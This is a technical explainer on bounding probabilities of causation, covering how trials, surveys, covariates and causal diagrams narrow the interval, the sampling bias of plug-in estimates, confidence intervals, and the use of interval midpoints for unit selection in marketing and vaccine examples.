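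A carrier who knows her status should use the carriers' interval, 0.76 to 0.78, which lies outside the averaged interval of 0.38 to 0.49. Mueller, Li and Pearl, in *Causes of Effects*, explain this with a coin toss. Someone bets a dollar on heads (the treatment) or on tails (no treatment). Either bet wins half the time, so a trial shows only that the probability of benefit is between 0 and 0.5. Dividing the bets by how the coin landed gives exactly 0.5, because the coin lands heads half the time, and only then does betting on heads win where betting on tails would lose. For someone who knows that the coin landed heads, the probability is 1. This doesn't conflict with 0.5, which is the probability for a toss whose result is unknown.

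### A breast-cancer study

Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, applied the method to 192 breast-cancer patients from a registry in northern Alberta. They treated a high receptor level as the exposure and bounded the share of patients who would die with a high level but survive with a low one. At each stage of the disease, this share can't exceed the death rate with a high level or the survival rate with a low level.

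| Stage at diagnosis | Patients | Died, high level | Died, low level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 5 of 55 | 2 of 12 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 96 | 17 of 74 | 9 of 22 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 29 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 0.14 |

Dividing the patients by stage narrows the interval from 0–0.237 to 0–0.168. The lower end stays at zero because patients with a high receptor level died less often at every stage. The upper end falls because of stage 3, where 60% of patients with a high level died but only two of the fourteen with a low level (14%) survived. If four had survived, the upper end would have been 0.19.

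These data are observational, and Kuroki and Cai assume that comparing patients at the same stage removes all confounding. Stage is also a doubtful covariate. If receptor level influences how far a tumour has spread by the time doctors find it, then stage is partly a result of the exposure.

Mueller and colleagues exclude variables affected by the treatment. They have a better argument than Kuroki and Cai, who think such variables can serve as well as any others. If a drug causes inflammation in some patients, the inflamed patients in a trial's treated group include people whom the drug inflamed, while those in the control group became inflamed without it. Comparing these inflamed patients doesn't show how the same people would do with and without the drug. Kuroki and Cai's formula is still correct for such a variable, but the trial doesn't provide the numbers it requires.

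Mueller and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of figures with one covariate that the treatment does not affect. Dividing the population by the covariate narrowed the interval in 86% of them, and the average width fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Real covariates may narrow the interval more or less than random ones, but big reductions like the one from severity above are probably unusual.

### Assuming that the treatment harms no one

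Assuming monotonicity narrows the interval much further, to a single point equal to the average effect (0.28 in the running example), so survey data and covariates cannot narrow it any more. Epidemiologists who study hazardous exposures call the equivalent assumption "no-prevention", meaning that the exposure protects nobody from the disease.

Data can refute monotonicity. If a treatment harms no one, then giving it to more people can't lower the recovery rate. Recovery when no one is treated (q), when people choose for themselves (r) and when everyone is treated (p) must therefore satisfy

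q ≤ r ≤ p

In Mueller and Pearl's example, 70% of men survive when they choose whether to take the drug, but only 49% would survive if all of them took it, so the drug must harm some men. A covariate can also reveal harm. Among the non-carriers above, 40% recover without the drug and 20% recover with it, so it harms at least one in five of them, even though its average effect across all patients is strongly positive.

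Passing these tests does little to establish monotonicity. For Dawid and Senn's drug the three rates are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.49, in the order monotonicity requires, yet the drug may harm up to 12% of people. The tests detect harm only where it outweighs benefit in some comparison. The data prove monotonicity only if they bring the upper limit on harm to zero. In a trial this limit is the smaller of q and 1 − p, so it is zero only if nobody recovers without the treatment or everybody recovers with it. Survey data can occasionally bring it to zero, as they do for the women in Mueller and Pearl's example, but then the data already determine the probability of benefit and the assumption is unnecessary.

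Medical knowledge may be a better guide than recovery rates to whether a treatment ever harms anyone. Blood thinners prevent clots but cause bleeding, so they probably kill some patients who would otherwise have lived. A fatal bleed doesn't strictly prove harm, though, since the patient might have died of a clot without the drug.

A weaker assumption, such as a limit on the share of people harmed, is often easier to defend. The share who benefit equals the share harmed plus the average effect, so if a drug has an average effect of 28 percentage points and harms at most 2% of people, it helps between 28% and 30%.

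### Finding the interval by linear programming

Trial results, surveys, covariates and assumptions about harm all rule out some otherwise possible populations. Linear programming can combine any of them without a new formula each time. For Dawid and Senn's drug, the unknowns are the shares of the eight kinds of people described earlier, one for each combination of response type and natural choice. H stands for helped, M for harmed, E for people who recover either way and N for people who recover neither way, with subscript 1 for choosers and 0 for avoiders.

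Every figure in the data then becomes an equation:

| Figure | Equation |
|---|---|
| Chose the drug and recovered | H₁ + E₁ = 0.20 |
| Chose the drug and did not recover | M₁ + N₁ = 0.50 |
| Avoided the drug and recovered | M₀ + E₀ = 0.10 |
| Avoided the drug and did not recover | H₀ + N₀ = 0.20 |
| Recover if everyone is treated | H₁ + E₁ + H₀ + E₀ = 0.49 |
| Recover if no one is treated | M₁ + E₁ + M₀ + E₀ = 0.21 |

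The last step is to find the smallest and largest values of H₁ + H₀ among all sets of eight nonnegative shares that satisfy the equations. The six equations leave two of the eight shares free, and we can take these to be H₁ and H₀. The other six follow by subtraction. For example, M₁ = H₁ − 0.09 and E₁ = 0.20 − H₁, and neither can be negative, so H₁ must lie between 0.09 and 0.20. In the same way, H₀ must lie between 0.19 and 0.20. H₁ and H₀ can vary independently within these ranges, so the smallest possible sum is 0.09 + 0.19 = 0.28 and the largest is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40.

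Larger problems have more dimensions, but the smallest and largest values still occur at corners, and standard software finds them quickly. Tian and Pearl explain that the resulting bounds are sharp because the search covers every possible population.

Extra information adds equations or inequalities to the system. Monotonicity adds M₁ = M₀ = 0, which leaves a single solution with a benefit of 0.28. The belief that the drug harms at most 2% of people adds M₁ + M₀ ≤ 0.02. A covariate with two values doubles the unknowns to sixteen and gives each group its own six equations. Adding monotonicity to Mueller and Pearl's figures for men leaves no solution, so the assumption contradicts those data.

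*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) also extends the method to ordinal outcomes by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the treatment worsens no one's outcome. With five outcome levels, this assumption rules out ten of the 25 combinations of the two potential outcomes.

### What a causal diagram adds

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Most of its information is in the missing arrows, each of which means that one variable has no direct effect on another. A diagram can show, for instance, that a set of measured covariates accounts for all the confounding between treatment and outcome, which lets researchers calculate p and q for each group from a survey, without a trial.

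Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with an invented survey of 700 patients. Among those who took a drug 68% recovered, against 54% of those who didn't, and the manufacturer claims the credit. The results by sex look very different:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 of 110 | 13 of 120 |
| Men | 313 of 354 | 114 of 116 |

If sex is the only confounder, using it only to correct p and q puts the probability of benefit between 0 and 0.297. Averaging the intervals for women and men gives 0 to 0.015, and Mueller and colleagues round the upper bound to 0.01. Hardly any women recover with the drug, and nearly all men recover without it, so it could have helped very few people in either group.

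Sometimes researchers know what the confounder is but can't record it. Peña (2023), in *Bounding the probabilities of benefit and harm through sensitivity parameters and proxies*, imagines a law against recording which patients belong to a minority group. An epidemiologist can still roughly estimate the lowest and highest survival rates either group would have under each option, and those limits also apply to people's unobserved outcomes. The survey alone gives an interval of 0 to 0.79, the rough estimates narrow it to 0.15 to 0.65, and recording the group would have given 0.30 to 0.42.

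Diagrams also make it possible to use a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. Dividing patients by a mediator isn't valid, for the reason already given, but a mediator can still limit the benefit. Suppose a drug affects recovery only through inflammation. Half of inflamed patients and half of uninflamed patients recover, and the inflammation rate is 10% with the drug and 10% without it. The recovery rates alone put the benefit between 0 and 0.5. But the drug can help only people whose inflammation it changes. At most 10% of patients would be inflamed only with the drug, and at most 10% only without it. At most half of each group would recover with the drug and not otherwise, so the benefit is at most 0.10. In Mueller and colleagues' simulations, a mediator that mediated the whole effect reduced the interval's average width from 0.26 to 0.17. One that mediated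 part of the effect narrowed the interval in only 13% of cases.

This narrowing depends on the assumption that the effects left out of the causal diagram don't exist. If the drug also affects recovery in some other way, the limit of 0.10 can be wrong, and the recovery rates alone wouldn't reveal the error.

Researchers rarely know the complete causal diagram. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* shows how to add what they do know to the linear programme. For example, one study may report results by age and another by sex, with no study reporting them by both. The programme then has unknowns for every combination of age and sex, but equations only for the measured totals. In simulations with six covariates, each measured separately, the average width was 0.397 with no covariates, 0.325 with the best single covariate and 0.317 with all six. Using all six always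 gives an interval at least as narrow as using one, but the best covariate provided most of the gain. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) requires only the order in which the variables can affect one another. For a binary treatment and outcome, it reproduces Tian and Pearl's bounds with eight unknowns.

### When the constraints are no longer linear

Linear programming works as long as every piece of information can be written as a sum of unknown shares. Many causal diagrams imply that two hidden causes are independent, so the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities. Because those probabilities are unknown, the resulting equation multiplies unknowns together and is no longer linear.

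Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, deal with the general case, in which the diagram can have any form and the data can come from any mixture of surveys and experiments. A hidden cause could take infinitely many values, but they prove that a finite number is always enough when the observed variables have finitely many values. For a binary treatment and outcome that share a hidden cause, eight values are enough, corresponding to the same eight kinds of people as before. The bounds can then be found by solving a polynomial programme, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints may contain products. The solution gives sharp bounds, but in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

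Zhang and colleagues therefore also approximate the answer by random sampling. Their program draws many models that fit the data and records the probability of benefit in each. In a test with 1,000 simulated observations and no trial data, the range of the draws matched the exact interval of 0 to 0.68. The true value was 0.19, but the data weren't enough to determine it.

Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, prove that calculating the bounds exactly is computationally hard even for diagrams with quite simple shapes, so they propose repeated model fitting. Their algorithm starts from a random guess about how common each kind of person is. It uses the guess to estimate which kind each observed person belongs to, updates the shares to match, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Each run produces one complete population that fits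 the data, and so one value for the probability of benefit. Other starting points lead to other populations, and the smallest and largest values form the interval. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* uses 30 starting points and reports that about 20 are usually enough.

Every value in the interval from repeated fitting comes from a population that fits the data, but the runs may miss the extremes, so the interval lies inside the exact one and may be too narrow. For someone who wants to rule out serious harm, an interval that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, so Zaffalon and colleagues also estimate how far theirs is likely to fall short of the exact one. A solver for polynomial programmes can also give too narrow an interval if it stops at a local optimum instead of the best overall solution.

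### Treatments and outcomes with several values

If surgery, chemotherapy and radiation could each cure a patient, kill them or do nothing, the patient has 27 possible response types, compared with four when there are two treatments and two outcomes. With n treatments and n outcomes, the linear programme has one unknown for each combination of the n to the power n response types and the n treatments a patient might naturally choose. That makes 8 unknowns when n is 2, 81 when n is 3, 1,024 when n is 4 and 100 billion when n is 10, so a formula for the bounds is useful.

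In *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, Li and Pearl (2022, published 2024) gave the first general formulas for the bounds. These formulas are recursive, so the bounds on a pattern of three potential outcomes depend on the bounds for patterns of two. They are valid but not always sharp. In *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, Shu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced them with nonrecursive formulas and checked by linear programming that these were sharp for three and four values.

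Shu and colleagues' example is an invented trial of adverts for a peach, a melon and a durian drink. A customer can ignore the drink, put it in the cart or buy it. The company wants the share of people who would buy the peach drink, ignore the melon one and put the durian one in the cart. In the trial, 77% buy the peach drink, 90% ignore the melon one and 74% put the durian one in the cart. In a survey, 900 people choose a drink for themselves:

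| Drink chosen | People | People who respond as in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Peach | 200 | 1 buys it |
| Melon | 118 | 45 ignore it |
| Durian | 582 | 483 put it in the cart |

Anyone who fits the whole pattern must respond that way to the drink they chose, so at most 1 + 45 + 483 = 529 of the 900 (0.588) fit it.

We get the lower end by subtracting from the 483 the largest number who might not fit the pattern. The trial implies that 207 of the 900 wouldn't buy the peach drink, and 199 of them chose it in the survey, so 8 did not. It also implies that 90 wouldn't ignore the melon drink, and 73 of them chose it, so 17 did not. Even if all 25 of these people were among the 483, 458 of the 900 would still fit the pattern, which makes the lower end 0.509. Li and Pearl's earlier formulas put it at 0.428, which would have left the company unsure whether most customers fit the pattern.

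It was only a conjecture that the new formulas were sharp for any number of values until Shu and Li proved it in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* in October 2026. They first show that the programme needs to record only which of the required responses each person has, instead of a complete response type, which makes it small enough to analyse. To find the lower end, they treat the problem as moving goods through a network. The people who have each required response must be distributed among the groups who chose the other options, and each group can take only a limited number before some people have to fit the whole pattern. A standard theorem about the largest possible flow through a network then gives the exact minimum. One formula now covers every such probability for discrete treatments and outcomes.

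Covariates help here too, for the same reason as before. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2027) considers a drug that people may take regularly, occasionally or never. It bounds the proportion of people who would stay free of diabetes with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use and develop diabetes with no use. In the paper's invented data, after adjustment for family history, each of these outcomes would occur in more than half of people at its level of use, and the bounds on the proportion with all three are 0 and 0.551. Dividing people by family history lowers the upper bound to 0.033, because in every family-history group one of the three outcomes occurs in only one person in thirty.

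## Estimating the interval from finite samples

The formulas for the interval are written for exact recovery rates and survey shares, but researchers have to estimate these from the people they recruit. The obvious approach, the plug-in method, is to put the observed frequencies into the formulas. On average, this gives an interval that is too narrow.

### Why plug-in intervals are too narrow

The upper end of the interval is the smallest of four terms. Sampling error makes some estimates too high and others too low, and taking the smallest tends to select one that is too low. The lower end is the largest of four terms, so its estimate tends to be too high.

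The bias is worst when terms are equal. Suppose that 40% of treated patients recover in the trial of Dawid and Senn's drug, instead of 49%. Two of the terms for the upper end, p and a + d, are then both 0.40, and the other two are much larger. To keep things simple, suppose also that each of the two estimates is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low:

| Estimate of p | Estimate of a + d | Estimated upper end |
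|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each estimate is right on average, but the smaller of the two has an average of 0.375. Realistic sampling error gives a similar result. With 100 treated patients and a survey of 100 people, the estimated upper end averages about 0.372. With 10,000 of each, the shortfall is only 0.003, but the estimate is still too low in three samples out of four. With the original 49%, the terms are 0.49 and 0.40, and the shortfall is only about 0.003 even with samples of 100.

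Dividing people into covariate groups makes the bias worse. Covariates narrow the interval because the tightest limit can differ from group to group, but each group also has its own noisy minimum and maximum. Suppose the two terms are tied at 0.40 in every group. With 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 survey respondents, the shortfall is about 0.009 with a single group and about 0.028 with ten equal groups. Averaging the ten groups partly cancels their random errors but not the bias, which has the same direction in every group. Some of the narrowing that covariates seem to provide may therefore be noise.

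Sampling error can also produce an impossible interval, with the estimated lower end above the estimated upper end. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, the lower end is r − q and the upper end is p, and both are exactly 0.49, so this would happen in about half of all samples, however large. An analyst who finds this shouldn't immediately conclude that the trial and the survey describe different people.

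Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, correct the bias by adjusting each term for its precision before choosing between them. For the upper end of the interval, they add a multiple of each term's standard error to its estimate and take the smallest total. Suppose one term has an estimate of 0.38 and a standard error of 0.06, and another has an estimate of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.01. The plug-in method picks 0.38. Adding one standard error to each gives 0.44 and 0.41, so the corrected method picks the second, more precise term. A small multiple gives a corrected estimate of the upper end, and a larger one gives a confidence limit.

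The corrected upper end is at or above the true one in at least half of large samples, a property called half-median unbiasedness. This guarantee is modest, but no method can remove the bias entirely in every case. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) adds that the usual standard error is also wrong, because it reflects only the uncertainty in the term selected in the sample.

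### Covering the true value or the whole interval

A 95% confidence interval for an ordinary quantity contains the true value in 95% of samples. When the quantity is partially identified, a researcher can choose a confidence interval that contains the true value in 95% of samples or one that contains the whole identification interval that often. The second requirement is stricter, because a confidence interval that contains the whole identification interval also contains the true value.

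In Dawid and Senn's drug example, with 1,000 patients in each trial group and 1,000 people in the survey, the standard error is about 0.020 for the lower end of 0.28 and 0.015 for the upper end of 0.40. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.240 to 0.430. Intervals calculated this way cover the whole range in at least 95% of samples.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that a confidence interval can be narrower if it only has to cover the true value, not the whole range between the bounds. If the true probability of benefit is 0.40, the interval could miss it by ending too low. It could also miss it by starting too high, but only if the estimate of the lower bound were more than seven standard errors too high. The whole 5% risk of error can therefore go on one side, which reduces the multiple of the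 standard error from 1.96 to 1.645 and gives an interval from 0.246 to 0.425. Intervals calculated this way contain any given true value from 0.28 to 0.40 in at least 95% of samples, but they contain the whole range in only about 90%.

The shortcut fails when the identification interval is narrow compared with the sampling error, because the confidence interval can then miss on either side. At zero width, a multiple of 1.645 covers the true value in only 90% of samples. It would also give a shorter confidence interval for a partially identified quantity than for an identified one, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiple C that solves

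Φ(C + w) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where w is the width of the identification interval divided by the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The solution is 1.96 when w is 0, about 1.77 when w is 0.5, about 1.68 when w is 1, and close to 1.645 when w is large.

The width w must be estimated, and the estimate is least reliable when the interval is narrow. To account for this, Stoye (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Interval Identified Parameters*, treats a width below a small threshold as zero, which lengthens the confidence interval. Stoye also lets the confidence interval be empty if the estimated lower end is far enough above the upper end, and interprets an empty interval as evidence against the assumptions.

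A confidence interval can be designed to cover the whole range of possible values or only the true value, and the choice often makes little difference. Stoye uses a survey that asked 3,860 workers how likely they were to lose their jobs, and 172 did not answer. Filling in 0% for all the missing answers gives an average of 14.10%, and filling in 100% gives 18.55%. The 95% confidence interval is 13.36% to 19.48% for covering that whole range and 13.48% to 19.33% for covering only the true average.

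Stoye thinks the choice between covering the true value and covering the whole range depends on whether we could learn the true value in principle. Workers who skipped the question presumably had an answer, so covering the true average seems sensible. Someone who believes we could only ever learn the range may prefer to cover the range. The probability of benefit looks more like this second case because no one can observe both of a person's potential outcomes, although knowing the biological mechanism might sometimes let us determine the probability.

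### A simulation of learned covariate groups

Neither kind of confidence interval is reliable if the estimated ends are biased. In November 2026, Deja tested how much this bias matters when researchers use the data to choose the covariate groups. The method compresses many covariates into a few groups, keeping as much information as possible about treatment choices and outcomes. It learns the groups from one half of the sample and applies them to the other, then swaps the halves.

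The simulated study assigned a third of people to treatment, a third to no treatment and a third to choose for themselves. Each person had a hidden profile that influenced their response type and 12 of their yes-or-no covariates. Four other covariates were noise. Some versions added 12 decoy covariates that sorted people into clear clusters unrelated to their response to treatment.

The method worked best when 85% of the people in each of three profiles shared a response type. The interval for the probability of benefit was then 0.253 wide without covariates and 0.130 wide with all of them. With 1,500 people, the learned groups achieved 85% of this possible narrowing without the decoys and 80% with them. With 300 people, they achieved 57% and 48%. When only 60% of each profile shared a response type, the figures for 1,500 people fell to 71% and 57%.

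Ordinary clustering on the covariates alone did just as well with 1,500 people and no decoys, but with decoys it found the wrong clusters and didn't narrow the interval at all. A standard clustering algorithm applied to each person's predicted choices and outcomes did almost exactly as well as Deja's method, so the gain seems to come from using the outcomes and not from how the method compresses the covariates.

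Those percentages describe the intervals that the learned groups would give with unlimited data. Deja also compared two ways to estimate the intervals from a sample, the plug-in method and a simple alternative. The alternative uses one half of the sample to decide which term is smallest or largest in each group and the other half to estimate that term. Since the second half isn't used to choose the term, its errors don't favour low or high values. Choosing the wrong term only makes the interval wider, because every upper term is a valid upper limit and every lower term a valid lower limit.

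These are the average widths in the version with decoys and 85% profiles:

| | 300 people | 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Interval from the learned groups with unlimited data | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| Plug-in estimate | 0.157 | 0.147 |
| Estimate with terms chosen on separate data | 0.260 | 0.174 |
| 95% confidence interval, plug-in | 0.318 | 0.221 |
| 95% confidence interval, terms chosen on separate data | 0.477 | 0.265 |
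| 95% confidence interval, plug-in, no covariate groups | 0.427 | 0.335 |

With 300 people, the plug-in estimate of the interval was about a fifth too narrow. Across the sample sizes and grouping methods in the main experiment, the plug-in confidence intervals contained each end of the identification interval in 78.5% to 100% of samples. With terms chosen on separate data, they did so in 93.0% to 100%.

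The plug-in intervals still contained the true probability of benefit in at least 93% of samples in every setting, because that probability lay well inside the identification interval. An analyst with real data can't know this, since a population whose true probability is at one end of that interval would produce the same data. The confidence interval therefore has to cover the true probability in that case too.

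The more reliable method needs a fairly large sample to be worthwhile. With 300 people, its interval was longer than the one that ignored covariates. In this favourable case, it became the shorter of the two somewhere between 600 and 900 people, depending on how the method predicted choices and outcomes. All the data were simulated, and Deja gave the method the number of groups to look for, which a researcher with real data would have to guess.

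### How many people a study needs

Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, gave the first formula for the sample size. With m trial records and n observational records, they put the 95% margin of error for either end of the interval at no more than

1.96 × (√(1/m) + √(1/n))

A margin of 0.05 requires 6,147 records of each kind. The number is this high because one term, p − q + b + c, combines four estimated probabilities. A single rate such as p would need 385 records of each kind, and a difference such as p − q would need 1,537. In simulations with 385 and 1,537 records, the estimated lower end of the interval was sometimes above the true probability of benefit.

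The formula adds the margins of the four estimates as if all the errors always pushed in the same direction. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, add the variances instead, which allows independent errors to cancel partly. The margin becomes

1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n))

and 1,921 records of each kind are enough for a margin of 0.05. For Dawid and Senn's drug, whose interval is only 0.12 wide, a margin of 0.05 at each end is large. A margin of 0.01 would take 25 times as many records, or about 48,000 of each kind.

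This formula relies on the estimated ends being roughly normally distributed. When two terms tie, the distribution isn't normal even in huge samples, and the standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also fails. Cheng and colleagues offer a numerical method for ties but expect to need it rarely, since exact ties are unusual. But near-ties are probably common enough to matter in small samples, as the coverage failures in Deja's study suggest.

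### Predicting intervals for groups with too little data

These sample sizes apply to each group separately, and the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of traits. In *Learning Probabilities of Causation from Finite Population Data* (2022), Li, Jiang and colleagues simulated people with 15 observed yes-or-no traits, which make 32,768 possible combinations. They generated five million trial records and five million observational ones. Only 529 combinations (1.6%) met their threshold for enough data, which was appearing more than 1,300 times in each set. If the records had been spread evenly, every combination would have fallen short, with about 153 records of each kind.

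Li and colleagues used a neural network to predict intervals for all 32,768 combinations of the 15 traits. They calculated plug-in intervals for the 529 combinations and trained the network on 423 of them, with the traits as input and the two ends of the interval as output. The network's average error was 0.078 for the lower end and 0.137 for the upper end, which they call acceptable given so few training examples. But errors of that size are too large for many decisions, since the whole interval for Dawid and Senn's drug is 0.12 wide.

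Later networks were more accurate. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports an average error of about 0.02 across 32,768 groups after training on about 2,000 groups. *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of about 0.03 in four simulated populations, despite using only 100,000 to 200,000 records. That is roughly 80% lower than the error of the methods it was compared against.

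These results come from simulations in which fairly simple rules link people's traits to their outcomes. The training groups are the ones with the most data, and in real populations rare groups may respond differently from common ones. A low average error doesn't guarantee that a predicted interval contains the truth. A network trained on plug-in intervals also learns their bias.

Patil, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal EpiNets*, try to fix the plug-in problems within the network. The design prevents the predicted probabilities from contradicting one another, as trial and survey estimates sometimes do. The network also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and uses it in a precision correction like that of Chernozhukov and colleagues. In the paper's tests, the intervals kept the intended coverage where standard methods fell short.

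### Confidence intervals around the midpoint

An analyst who reports the midpoint of the interval may want to attach a margin of error to it. The midpoint is the average of two estimated ends, so calculating a margin is easy. For Dawid and Senn's drug, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| People in each trial group and in the survey | For the midpoint | For the probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|
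| 1,000 | 0.315 to 0.365 | 0.246 to 0.425 |
| 100,000 | 0.337 to 0.343 | 0.277 to 0.403 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.340 to 0.340 | 0.280 to 0.400 |

As the sample grows, the confidence interval for the midpoint shrinks to zero width, while the confidence interval for the probability of benefit shrinks only to the identification interval. If the drug harms no one, the true probability of benefit is 0.28. The midpoint's interval would usually exclude that value with 1,000 people in each group, and almost always in a larger study. The narrow interval is correct for the midpoint, but a reader could easily mistake it for a precise estimate of the probability of benefit.

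It would help to report how much of the width of a confidence interval for the probability of benefit comes from sampling error and how much would remain with unlimited data. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) does this for average effects estimated from observational data. Its method can sometimes show with high probability that collecting more of the same data won't help identify the best action.

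## How the midpoint came to be used to rank and select people

A phone company wants to keep customers from leaving by offering them a discount. Some customers would stay anyway, so the company would gain nothing by giving them the discount. Others would leave even with it. A few would leave only because of the offer, perhaps because it reminds them that they are paying for a service they no longer want, or because claiming the discount annoys them. The company wants to reach only the customers who would stay with the offer and leave without it. These customers are the helped type, and no trial or survey can identify them individually.

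In *Unit Selection Based on Counterfactual Logic*, Li and Pearl (2019) called this the unit selection problem and proposed scoring each group of customers by its expected payoff. The data usually give only an interval for that payoff, so Li and Pearl used the interval's midpoint as the score.

Companies already had two ways to choose whom to target. They could run an A/B test, a randomized trial in which half the customers get the offer, and then target the groups whose renewals rose most. This measures the average effect but doesn't account for discounts wasted on people who would have stayed anyway. They could also train a model on past records to predict who was about to leave, but this doesn't show which of those customers a discount would keep.

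### A payoff for each response type

Li and Pearl ask the manager to assign a value to making the offer to one person of each response type. In their example, a customer who stays because of the offer is worth $100, the $140 profit minus the $40 discount. A customer who would have stayed anyway costs $60, the $40 discount plus $20 for further discounts they may come to expect. A customer who leaves either way costs nothing, and one who leaves because of the offer costs the $140 profit.

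As before, p is the share who stay if everyone gets the offer, q is the share who stay if no one does, and B is the probability of benefit. The trial then fixes the other three shares in terms of B:

| Response type | Customer's behaviour | Share | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | stays only with the offer | B | β = 100 |
| Stays either way | stays with or without it | p − B | γ = −60 |
| Stays neither way | leaves with or without it | 1 − q − B | θ = 0 |
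| Harmed | leaves only with the offer | B − (p − q) | δ = −140 |

Multiplying each share by its payoff and collecting the terms that contain B gives

average payoff = γp + θ(1 − q) − δ(p − q) + (β − γ − θ + δ) × B

Everything before the last term comes from the trial. The last term is the probability of benefit, B, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the manager's payoffs. The payoff therefore has an interval, whose width is the absolute value of the constant times the width of the interval for B. If the constant is zero, B drops out and the trial gives the exact payoff.

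How much the unknown share matters depends on the size of the constant. With the payoffs above, the constant is 100 + 60 − 0 − 140 = 20, which is small compared with the payoffs. In a later example about a car maker, the payoffs are as large as $50,000 but the constant is $2,000. If B could lie anywhere in a range 0.5 wide, the payoff per customer would vary by only $1,000.

Unit selection involves scoring groups and searching all combinations of customer traits for the group with the highest score. *An Algorithm and Complexity Results for Causal Unit Selection* (2023) addresses this search when the causal model is fully specified. Such a model, which companies rarely have for their customers, gives every group an exact payoff, so there is no need to choose a value from an interval.

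### The customer-retention example

Li and Pearl invent two groups of 700 customers and offer the deal to a random 350 in each. In group 1, 262 of the 350 customers with the offer stay, against 175 of the 350 without it. In group 2 the numbers are 87 and 52. Outside the trial, 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 renew. With these payoffs the formula becomes 80p − 140q + 20B:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
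|---|---|---|
| Stay with the offer (p) | 0.749 | 0.249 |
| Stay without it (q) | 0.500 | 0.149 |
| Probability of benefit (B) | 0.249 to 0.500 | 0.151 to 0.249 |
| Part known from the trial (80p − 140q) | −$10.11 | −$0.91 |
| Payoff per customer | −$5.14 to −$0.11 | $2.11 to $4.06 |
| Midpoint | −$2.63 | $3.09 |
| Payoff in the simulated population | −$4 | $3 |

Group 1 ranks first in the A/B test because the offer raises renewals there by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 in group 2. Li and Pearl also try a weighted version, 100p − 140q, which allows for the cost of the discount. Group 1 still ranks first, at $4.86 against $4.06. The formula leaves out only the extra $20 lost on each customer who would stay either way. These customers make up between 25% and 50% of group 1 and at most 10% of group 2, so including the $20 reverses the ranking.

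The example is a good argument for counting payoffs by response type. Li and Pearl also take it to show that the midpoint is "adequate for selecting the desired individuals", but that doesn't follow, because the two intervals don't overlap. Group 1 loses money and group 2 makes money at every possible value of B, so ranking by the lower or upper ends would also pick group 2. Even without the renewal rates from outside the trial, group 2's payoff is between $1.09 and $4.06. The paper's other example, about online advertising, uses payoffs for which the constant is zero, so it has no interval or midpoint.

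Li and Pearl also vary the payoff for a harmed customer in group 1 and plot the results. The midpoint comes closer to the true payoff than either A/B score does, but it can still have the wrong sign. Suppose driving a customer away costs $100 instead of $140. The constant rises from 20 to 60, which widens group 1's interval to between −$5.14 and $9.94. The midpoint is $2.40, while the true payoff is −$2. A company that made the offer to every group with a positive midpoint would lose money on group 1. The same happens at any cost between $60 and $119.

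### Two vaccine examples

In a later example the midpoint does affect the decision. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Unit Selection*, imagine a vaccine maker that wants to know which of two groups should get its vaccine. They count +1 for each person the vaccine protects and −1 for everyone else, including those it harms and those for whom it makes no difference. The formula then reduces to 2B − 1, which is positive only if the vaccine protects more than half the group.

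| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid infection if vaccinated | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Avoid infection if unvaccinated | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of benefit | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Payoff | −0.40 to 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Midpoint | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| Payoff in the simulated population | −0.30 | 0.30 |

These intervals also use survey figures of 40% for group 1 and 5% for group 2. The paper describes these figures as the rates of avoiding infection among vaccinated people, but its scores match only if the figures are the rates for each whole group.

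Group 2 clearly comes first, and its payoff is certainly positive. Group 1's interval contains zero, so the data aren't enough to decide whether to vaccinate it. Its midpoint is negative, so the midpoint rule excludes it. This is correct here because Li and Pearl chose to simulate a population in which the vaccine protects 35% of group 1. A population in which it protects 55% would produce the same trial and survey figures, but group 1's payoff would be 0.10, and excluding it would be wrong.

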